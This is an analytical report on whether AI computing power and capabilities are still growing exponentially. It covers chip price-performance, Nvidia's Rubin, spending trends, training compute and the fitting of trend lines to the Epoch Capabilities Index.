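Someone training an AI model cares about how many calculations a chip does per second and what they cost. Both depend on the length of the numbers in those calculations. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or less precisely in 16, 8 or 4, and a chip can calculate faster with shorter numbers.

When the number of bits used for each number stays fixed, AI chips have improved at about the pace of Moore's law. Epoch AI studied 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 and found that speed on 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 2.6. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) gives the same doubling time for 16-bit numbers. The introduction to Epoch AI's hardware database gives a slower rate of about 20% a year for raw speed, before adding the gains from specialised circuits and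 shorter numbers. With those gains included, performance per chip has grown by about 60% a year since 2015, doubling every year and a half.

Price-performance, the calculations per second for each dollar of hardware, has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Epoch AI's data on chip sales suggest faster growth since 2023, at 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculated this figure by dividing the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It multiplied each chip's speed by the length of the numbers the chip processes, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as higher performance.

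The faster figure is weak evidence of an acceleration. Its 90% range runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years, and the data cover only three years and one major change of chip generation. Price-performance grew just 6% a year until mid-2024, which on its own would have looked like a stall, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

Chip prices also depend on the seller's profit margin. Nvidia charges its customers a large margin, while Google gets its own chips at closer to the cost of production. The best Google chip in the data offers about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average purchase at the end of 2025. If Nvidia cut its margin, or more buyers moved to cheaper suppliers, performance per dollar would jump without any technical progress.

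All of these figures are peak speeds from specification sheets. AI training usually achieves between 20% and 70% of the peak, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI found that up to 2023 memory speed doubled only every 4.1 years, more slowly than calculation speed. Nvidia has since closed some of that gap. Rubin's memory delivers up to 22 terabytes a second, against 3.3 for the H100 four years earlier, a doubling about every 18 months. A measure based only on calculations misses this kind of progress. In one year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

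### Where the gains came from

The H100 does about 100 times as much computation as the P100 of 2016, with five times as many transistors. Most of the remaining factor of 20 came from using numbers with fewer bits and from tensor cores, circuits that only multiply blocks of numbers, which is most of what neural networks compute. A general-purpose circuit has to fetch and decode an instruction for every few operations. A tensor core processes a whole block at once, so much less of its time and energy goes to fetching and decoding.

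The gain from the H100 to Rubin is easier to break into parts because both chips have tensor cores. The H100 peaked at about 2 petaflops, or 2 million billion operations a second, in its fastest 8-bit format. Rubin reaches 50 petaflops with 4-bit numbers when running a finished model, which is about 25 times as fast, four years later.

With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the H100 ran at almost 1 petaflop and Rubin runs at 4, based on NVIDIA's figure for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips. Rubin is four times as fast with 4.2 times the transistors, so work per transistor at this precision has not improved since 2022.

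| Source of the gain, H100 to Rubin | Factor | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|
| A second die in the package | 2 | Yes, but cost and power rise with it |
| Denser transistors | 2 | Yes, in slower steps |
| Shorter numbers, and more circuitry devoted to them | 6 | Mostly not |

The largest factor, the use of shorter numbers, is also the closest to its limit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Epoch AI concludes that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and have little or no room to go further. Short numbers also work less well for training than for running a finished model, and Rubin's peak for training is 35 petaflops rather than 50.

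Specialised circuits have a different limit, which is that they speed up only part of a program. If multiplication takes up 80% of the running time, even infinitely fast multiplication makes the whole program only five times faster. As Nvidia's tensor cores got faster, for example, another step called softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into proportions, became a bottleneck, so Nvidia gave Rubin faster circuits for softmax too. Designers can keep removing such bottlenecks, but each fix is a separate invention, and the next may not bring as large a gain as tensor cores did.

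Larger packages are the easiest of the four methods to repeat, but the least valuable. A package with four dies would be about twice as fast as Rubin, but it would also need about twice the silicon and twice the electricity, so it would keep performance per chip on trend but do little for performance per dollar. Increasing transistor density is the only method that manufacturers can repeat and that also makes computation cheaper, provided newer processes don't raise the cost of silicon as fast as they shrink the transistors.

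### Is Moore's law dead?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared Moore's law dead in September 2022, when reporters asked him about the high prices of the company's new graphics cards. He argued that silicon wafers had become much more expensive, so customers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money every year or two. Pat Gelsinger, who then ran Intel, replied within days that the law still held, and promised a trillion transistors in a single package by 2030.

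Huang was talking about cost and Gelsinger about the number of transistors. Both had a commercial interest, since Huang was defending his prices and Gelsinger was trying to win customers for Intel's factories. Gelsinger's claim is weaker because he later conceded that the doubling now took closer to three years, and because his target of a trillion transistors was for a whole package, which is easier to reach than the same target for a single die. Rubin has already passed a trillion if the transistors in its memory count.

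Moore's own definition supports Huang. In 1965 Moore was tracking the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. A pair of dies at the maximum printable size is the most that Nvidia can build and sell, but not necessarily the cheapest way to buy transistors. The number of transistors on the largest chips could keep doubling for years after the number that minimises the cost of each one had stopped.

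Yet Nvidia also advertises progress far faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists this rate, known as "Huang's law", as a doubling every 1.08 years. That is faster than Epoch AI's own measurements of AI chips, even when they count the gains from shorter numbers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported that Rubin runs models five times as fast as Blackwell, but on 16-bit numbers it is about 1.6 times as fast, which matches the increase in transistors.

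Nvidia's boldest claim, reported in Wccftech's headline, is a 40-million-fold increase in compute in ten years, which would be a doubling every five months. The peak speed of a single chip rose only about 2,400 times from the P100 to Rubin, even comparing 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 with 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin. The remaining factor of 17,000 has to come from something else, such as wiring many more chips together. The claim therefore mostly reflects how large Nvidia's systems have become, and is little evidence of whether chips are still improving exponentially.

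### What a thousandfold increase buys

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, returned to the subject in October 2026 with *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). Most of the post first appeared in 2005 as *Singularity draft review*, his review of Kurzweil's book. In the review, he noted that on the existing trend, transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years, and that the industry's plans covered only another hundredfold increase in computing power. Chips then had hundreds of millions of transistors. Rubin has roughly a thousand times as many, so chips did not reach that limit when people expected them to.

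But Quiggin's main argument didn't depend on the limit. He pointed out that doubling every two years would increase chip performance a thousandfold in twenty years, and asked what people would do with it. Computers might do mostly the same things at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to economic growth would fade. Or digital technology might take over more and more of the economy, and the parts it took over would begin to improve as fast as chips.

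He also suggested that many problems may be like weather forecasting, where steady improvements in accuracy require exponentially more computation. Vinge described the same pattern of linear progress despite exponential improvement in hardware in his talk that year.

If Quiggin is right about AI, slower chip progress would make ability rise more slowly, but still in a straight line. On a fixed budget, ability would rise half as fast if price-performance doubled every four years instead of every two. AI developers have not had a fixed budget, however. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Price-performance has recently improved by 49% a year, which accounts for only about a quarter of the doublings in training compute.

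## Is the computing power behind AI still growing exponentially?

The computing power behind AI is still growing exponentially, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. A little over half of that growth comes from buyers spending more, and the rest from better chips. Spending can't rise this fast for many more years. When it levels off, computing power will still grow exponentially as long as chips keep improving, but at a much lower rate.

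| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 2022–2025 | 3.3× | 2.7–4.1× |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | – |
| Computation per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66× |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 1.84× | – |

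### Training runs

The fivefold yearly growth in training compute has multiplied it by about 10,000 since 2020. Growth over the longer term was slightly slower. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable AI models of all kinds grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a range of 3.7 to 4.6.

Developers now publish little about their best models, so it is hard to tell whether the pace held in 2025 and 2026. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, the record would have reached about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026.

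OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be near that level. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the model's training the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. If 100,000 Blackwell chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 8×10²⁶ operations in three months and 2.3×10²⁷ in nine. The efficiency and both durations are guesses, but if the efficiency is about right, only a very long run would have come close to the trend.

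The training compute of the most capable models had already fallen well behind a growth rate of five times a year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At five times a year, they would have reached 56 times. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used far more compute than most, but they were not clearly better than their rivals.

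The reason was a change in how developers train models. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, once took about 100 times as much compute as all the training that followed. For reasoning models, developers added much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training would now need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training.

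A saving like this can't last long. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it reaches 10% after four months and equals it after eight. After that, scaling it up further takes about as much compute as scaling up the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's larger cluster fits that forecast.

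Training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and other trends continued, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. Since 2018, according to Epoch AI, the number of chips in each run has grown 1.69 times a year, faster than the speed of the chips (1.41) or the length of the runs (1.53).

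### What training compute leaves out

The final training run is a small part of the compute that goes into a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share of that spending at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, or $500 million out of $5 billion. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12% and 23%. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so the final run's share of the actual calculations is probably somewhat higher.

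Final training runs alone can be a misleading measure of growth in AI computing power. Projections put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion, yet the company trained GPT-5 that year with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to distinguish training a model from running it, because much of the training consists of the model producing answers. And if a large model writes the training data for a small one, there is no obvious rule for whether the large model's compute counts as part of the small model's training compute.

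Running finished models, known as inference, now takes a large share of compute too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI gave research the larger share of its compute in 2024 but split it roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Reasoning models do more calculation for each answer, so some of their performance comes from compute that training figures leave out. Developers' total computing capacity is now a better measure of the input to AI than training compute, though it doesn't measure how well they use it.

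### The world's stock of AI chips

People often say that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in January 2026 that the combined power of all AI chips had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. The summary page *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% range of six to eight months for the doubling time.

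Epoch AI's newer figure of nine months, from October, measures growth in the computing power that manufacturers add each quarter, rather than in the total. The two grow at the same rate when growth is steady, but when growth in additions slows, growth in the total slows later. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia began selling the H100 in large numbers and demand surged after ChatGPT's release. Since then, they have grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

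In 2025, the total was therefore still growing faster than the additions. It tripled that year to the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, about 13 million of them new, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If additions grow 2.5 times in 2026, to 33 million, the total will grow by a factor of 2.7. It would then be doubling every eight and a half months, which is slower than in 2025 but still exponential.

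The present pace of growth is close to normal for the field, and 2023 was the unusual period. Epoch AI estimated, before Blackwell dominated sales, that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025.

Growth may have slowed again in 2026, but the evidence is weak. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin chips by July. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

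The largest single data centres have grown faster than the total. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power doubles every ten months. Together, these rates imply about 43% more computation per watt each year, close to the 40% that Rahman measured for individual chips.

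Known plans suggest that this record will rise more slowly. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis holds it, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a doubling about every 11 months. Another company could open a larger data centre by then, but one of this size takes about two years to build, so work on it would probably have to be under way already.

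### More money or better chips

The computing power that buyers get each year equals the money they spend multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. The growth rates multiply in the same way. With the January figure of 3.3 and a gain of 1.4 from better chips, spending had to supply the remaining factor of about 2.4. With Epoch AI's current figures, the split is

2.5 = 1.49 × 1.68

so spending on chips has to have grown about 68% a year. A separate figure supports this, because the largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year.

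On these numbers, spending accounts for 57% of the doublings. Given the uncertainty about chip prices, anything from 45% to 66% is plausible. The two rates also cover slightly different periods, and the balance between them has changed a great deal from year to year. The quarterly sales data behind Epoch AI's price-performance estimate make it possible to compare whole years, in constant dollars:

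| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Computation per dollar | 1.23× | 1.91× |
| Computing power bought | 3.8× | 3.1× |
| Share of growth due to spending | 85% | 43% |

In 2024, AI's computing power grew mainly because companies bought more chips. Better chips contributed more in 2025, as buyers switched to Blackwell. Gains of that size come with a new generation of chips, so 2025 was not a typical year.

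Nvidia's accounts show the same slowdown in spending. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the company's revenue from computing hardware grew 3.4-fold in the year to January 2024 and 2.6-fold in the next. Over the following three quarters, its annualized revenue from that hardware was only about 45% higher than the year before, although a strong final quarter would raise that.

Spending then picked up again. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this money went to land, buildings and ordinary servers rather than AI chips.

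The companies' forecasts for the full year imply that spending will be roughly the same in the fourth quarter as in the third. The forecasts add up to $720–740 billion, and the four companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter. But the forecasts have risen from about $640 billion in January, so the companies may well exceed the current ones too. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it wanted less.

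### If spending stopped rising

If buyers spent the same amount on chips every year from now on, the computing power they bought each year would grow only as fast as chips improved. At 49% a year, it would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. At 30% a year, which Epoch AI gives as the historical rate, it would double every 2.6 years.

Growth in the total would slow more gradually, because recent purchases make up so much of the total that buying at a constant rate would still add a lot. After several years of growth at 2.5 times a year, 60% of all computing power is less than a year old. The table starts from a total of 100 and assumes that no chips wear out.

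| Years from now | Growth continues at 2.5× | Flat spending, chips 49% better each year | Flat spending, no better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 250 | 189 | 160 |
| 2 | 625 | 323 | 220 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 521 | 280 |
| 4 | 3,906 | 817 | 340 |

If spending stays flat but chips keep improving, total computing power grows 89% in the first year and 57% in the fourth, with annual growth gradually approaching 49%. After four years, the total is about a fifth of what it would have been on the old path, but still eight times what it was at the start. Growth is linear only in the last column, which assumes that spending stays flat and chips stop improving.

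### How long spending can rise

Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it kept growing by 68% a year while the world economy grew by 5%, it would reach about 4% of output in three years and more than 6% in four. Spending can therefore keep growing this fast for a year or two, but probably not for five, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

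The leading developers can outpace the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power rose about 17-fold in those two years. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if their share were 20% and they grew fourfold a year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. If the world's total grew only 2.5 times a year, they would reach 80% in three. From then on they could grow no faster than the industry, and the industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling.

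Manufacturing has been the tightest physical limit so far. According to Epoch AI, the bottleneck in late 2024 was advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, and through 2025 it was fast memory. The industry kept growing through both shortages, so they suggest strained supply more than a hard limit on growth.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips do 40% more work per watt each year, the electricity they need grows about 1.8-fold a year, doubling every 14 months. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency listed grid connection delays among the constraints on data centres, and voters in a number of American communities rejected data centres that month. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the compute behind each frontier model could keep growing at current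 rates until around 2030 without hitting a fundamental bottleneck in chips or energy, though it noted that experts disagree about what comes after. This conclusion was about technical feasibility and did not address whether anyone would pay for the growth.

The best argument that they will is that demand is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text that AI services process was growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough because a small model needs far less compute than a large one to process the same amount of text, and nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are.

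Prices are more convincing evidence. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of renting computing power had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months in the spring of 2026. Buyers would not have paid more for the same chips if there had been a glut.

Revenue has also grown quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had tripled in twelve months to more than $40 billion. Anthropic's was close to $45 billion by May.

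But the two companies' combined revenue is only about an eighth of what the four largest buyers plan to spend in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since those buyers have other customers and their own uses for the chips. Still, if revenue tripled every year and spending grew by 70% a year, revenue would take almost four years to catch up. Capital spending already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the expansion, so until then more of the money will have to come from lenders and shareholders. Both have become more cautious. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and in November the Bank of England warned about the risks of the industry's borrowing. If the growth of computing power slows before 2030, a lack of finance is a more likely cause than engineering limits.

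## What do combined benchmark scores show?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most complete public record of AI capabilities. Its best score rose in an almost straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, at about 14 points a year. The best score then stayed flat for most of the summer and jumped in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 174. That is well above the earlier trend and may be the start of faster growth. But the evidence so far is two models from the same month, and the index's scale has shifted since the summer.

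### One benchmark at a time

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if it is neither too hard nor too easy. On a new, difficult benchmark, nearly every model scores close to zero, so real improvements don't show. Scores then climb quickly until the best models get almost everything right and scores level off. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this ceiling within one to three years. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, was once a standard test of language models. Frontier models now score above 88% on it, and *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) describes it as effectively used up. Scores on newer tests are approaching the ceiling too. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, the best score has risen from 31% to 83%, according to Globaia's *The Acceleration*.

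Even if models improve at a constant pace, a single benchmark can make progress look stalled at first, then extremely fast, then stalled again.

### How the index joins many benchmarks

Epoch AI took its solution from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. The method, item response theory, gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and connects them with one formula:

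probability of success = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ is an S-curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a discrimination of 0.21, while WeirdML has one of 0.08. The formula gives roughly these expected scores:

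| Ability (ECI) | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Under 1% | 12% |
| 130 | 4% | 23% |
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 160 | 95% | 76% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

Each row adds 10 points of ability. On ARC-AGI, going from 140 to 150 raises the score by 47 percentage points, while going from 160 to 170 raises it by only 4. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a much wider range of ability. If ability rises by 14 points a year, the best score goes from 5% to 95% in two years on a benchmark like ARC-AGI and in a little over five years on one like WeirdML.

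The ECI uses this calculation in reverse to estimate abilities from scores. Suppose one model scores 25% on ARC-AGI and a better one scores 72%. By the formula, they are about 10 points apart. A third model that gets nearly everything right is clearly better than the second, but measuring the gap between them requires a harder test that both have taken. Adding the two gaps gives the distance between the first and third models, even though no single test is informative about both. The actual calculation covers more than fifty benchmarks and estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together.

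It uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force the best scores to follow a straight line over time.

The formula doesn't determine the scale. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling them all and halving every discrimination changes nothing either. Epoch AI therefore has to choose two fixed points, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150:

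ECI = 130 + 20 × (θ − θ_Sonnet) / (θ_GPT-5 − θ_Sonnet)

One point is a twentieth of the gap in ability between those two models. The index's zero is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that a model at 174 is 16% more capable than one at 150, or to ask how long the index takes to double. Gaps between scores and changes in the trend's slope are meaningful. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, going from 140 to 150 is as impressive as going from 100 to 110, though people can dispute whether that makes a point a natural unit of ability.

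The two fixed points have no margin of error by definition, and margins tend to be wider for scores far above them. In the September 2026 data, the 90% range is about 3 points wide for o3, which scores 147, and more than 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5.

Combining benchmarks doesn't remove all their faults. Developers can tune their models to popular tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Developers also choose which of their own results to publish. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

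A single score also doesn't show how much a model's ability varies between fields. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for some fields, on the same scale as the main index. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress.

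### A straight line from September 2024 to June 2026

Epoch AI based its September 2026 trend on scores as of September 1. It split the models into reasoning models and the rest, selected those in each group that set a record when they came out, and fitted an ordinary regression line to each selection. The line for models without reasoning is based on ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models is based on thirteen, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises by 14 points a year.

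The reasoning models stay close to their line, with GPT-5 Pro the furthest from it at about 2 points below. There is also no sign of a bend, since the record rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 and by 14.9 between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. (Both rates are slightly above the slope of the line because o1-mini is a little below it and Claude Fable 5 a little above.) So up to June 2026, this index gives no evidence that AI progress was speeding up beyond the change that came with reasoning models.

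The reasoning line is steeper than the old one, and it was already almost 5 points higher when o1-mini came out, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the old line had continued, it would have reached about 147 by the end of November 2026. OpenAI's o3 reached that score in April 2025.

### Why an earlier analysis put the break in April 2024

The September figures revise the Epoch AI analysis that used data up to December 2025. It found that the record rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. That break came before the first reasoning model, and uncertainty in the date doesn't explain why, because the whole 90% range, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, is also before reasoning models appeared.

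The likely explanation is that the analysis required its two lines to meet at the break, so they could not represent a sudden jump. It tested 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one that gave the smallest errors. If the record jumps by 5 points and then climbs faster, the joined lines fit best when they turn upwards before the jump, because the steeper line has then already gained some height when the jump comes. In the September figures, the reasoning line extended backwards crosses the older line in early February 2024. Joined lines fitted to the same data would probably bend between that date and September, a range that includes April.

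The two sets of slopes differ less than they seem to. The new estimates of 6 points a year before the break and 14 after it are roughly within the earlier analysis's 90% ranges of 6 to 11 and 13 to 18. The earlier analysis also used data going back to December 2021, when few models had taken enough of the same tests, whereas the September fit starts in 2023. In both analyses, the frontier has moved about twice as fast since some point in 2024 as it did before.

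The evidence for a break is fairly good. Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, and two joined lines beat a single line in 90% of the samples on one standard criterion and in about 80% on a stricter one. But Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve, so it could not rule out gradual acceleration rather than a sudden break.

### Eight candidate curves

Epoch AI tested smooth curves in its April 2026 study, which compared forecasts from eight candidates on four measures of AI ability. In the formulas, y is the score, t is years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

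| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | Jumps once, then constant at a new rate |
| Line with a possible break | One line, or two that meet | May change once, at a date the data determine |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
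| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how accurately they forecast as it added one record at a time. For the ECI, it started with the records up to June 2024. It measured the errors over several periods of up to a year, but had decided in advance to rank the curves by their six-month errors.

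On the three measures where separating reasoning models from other models worked best (the ECI, mathematics and time horizons), reasoning models brought an immediate jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The result held when Epoch AI selected the data differently, such as by using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also held when Epoch AI filled in the days between records, because otherwise a developer that releases models more often can seem to progress faster.

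Epoch AI tested how secure the ranking was by leaving out one observation, or one block of days, at a time and checking whether a different curve ranked first. Several of the curves that bend upwards ranked first often enough that they could not be ruled out.

Epoch AI also chose the reasoning split with some hindsight, since it already knew that reasoning models had done well. The split's success doesn't prove that reasoning caused the acceleration. In the same few months, developers began to let models compute for longer before answering and to use much more reinforcement learning, and their effects can't be separated using this data.

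WeirdML was the only measure that showed no acceleration. Models get no outside tools on it, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such tight limits.

Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately targeted both, partly because a computer can check the answers automatically, which reinforcement learning needs. Tasks such as writing a good essay or giving sound business advice are harder to check, and progress on them may not have sped up as much. This seriously limits what we can conclude about AI in general from the 14 points a year. WeirdML complicates the explanation a little, because its tasks are also automatically scored programming problems, yet it showed no acceleration.

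### Before and after July 2026

The September line provides a test of the claims Musk and Altman made in July 2026. The last model it passes through came out on 9 June, so if the trend changed that summer, later models should depart from the line.

At first, new scores fell below the line. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored 161.1 and 161.6, slightly less than Claude Fable 5 had in June. By 1 September the line had risen to 165.2 while the record was still 162.5, more than two months behind. Anyone who had run the test that day would have concluded that progress was slowing. GPT-6 Astra, added to the index later, scored 166, about where the line was in late September.

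Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models have since taken the top of the index, though neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. The September fit had predicted a score of 168.6 for 26 November, with a 90% interval from 165.0 to 174.7. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra put the frontier at 174, about four and a half months ahead of the fitted line, which doesn't reach that score until the middle of April 2027.

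Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is right at the upper limit of that interval, which was 173.9 on 9 November, when the model came out. If the old trend still held, a new record would be that high only about one time in twenty. The score is 6 points above the trend line, almost three times as far from it as the furthest of the thirteen models used in the fit.

The record rose by 11.5 points in the five months from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, a rate of 27.5 points a year and nearly twice the earlier rate. Globaia reports that the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, shows a similar steepening among the company's models since October 2025. The faster rise in the record is the best evidence in the ECI that progress has accelerated again, but there are several reasons not to treat 27.5 points a year as a new trend.

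The record always moves unevenly over a few months. It rose at only 7 points a year between April and October 2025 and at 20 points a year over the next five months, yet both periods fall on the same straight line. The recent rate also depends on the starting point. It is 22 points a year when measured from GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, less than seven weeks before Claude Fable 5.

The scores are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5's 90% range runs from 159.3 to 165.8. If Claude Fable 5.2's range is about as wide and the two errors are independent, the true gain was between 7 and 16 points, or 17 to 38 points a year. The lower rate is only slightly faster than the old trend.

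The most awkward problem is that the September line and the November scores may be on slightly different scales. Epoch AI recalculates every score whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so an old model's score can change without being retested. The method has also changed. The September fit estimated uncertainty by recalculating the index from 500 resampled datasets, but Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian model, which directly produces a probability distribution for each ability. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

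Recalculation has changed some scores by several points. GPT-4 fell from 126 in the September data to 122 in November, while GPT-6 Astra rose from an initial 166 to 169. If Claude Fable 5's score had also risen by 3, the gain since June would be 8.5 points instead of 11.5, and the rate would fall to 20 points a year. GPT-4's lower score may also make the trend before reasoning models steeper and the acceleration of 2024 smaller. A proper comparison needs new trend lines fitted to the recalculated scores of all the earlier record holders.

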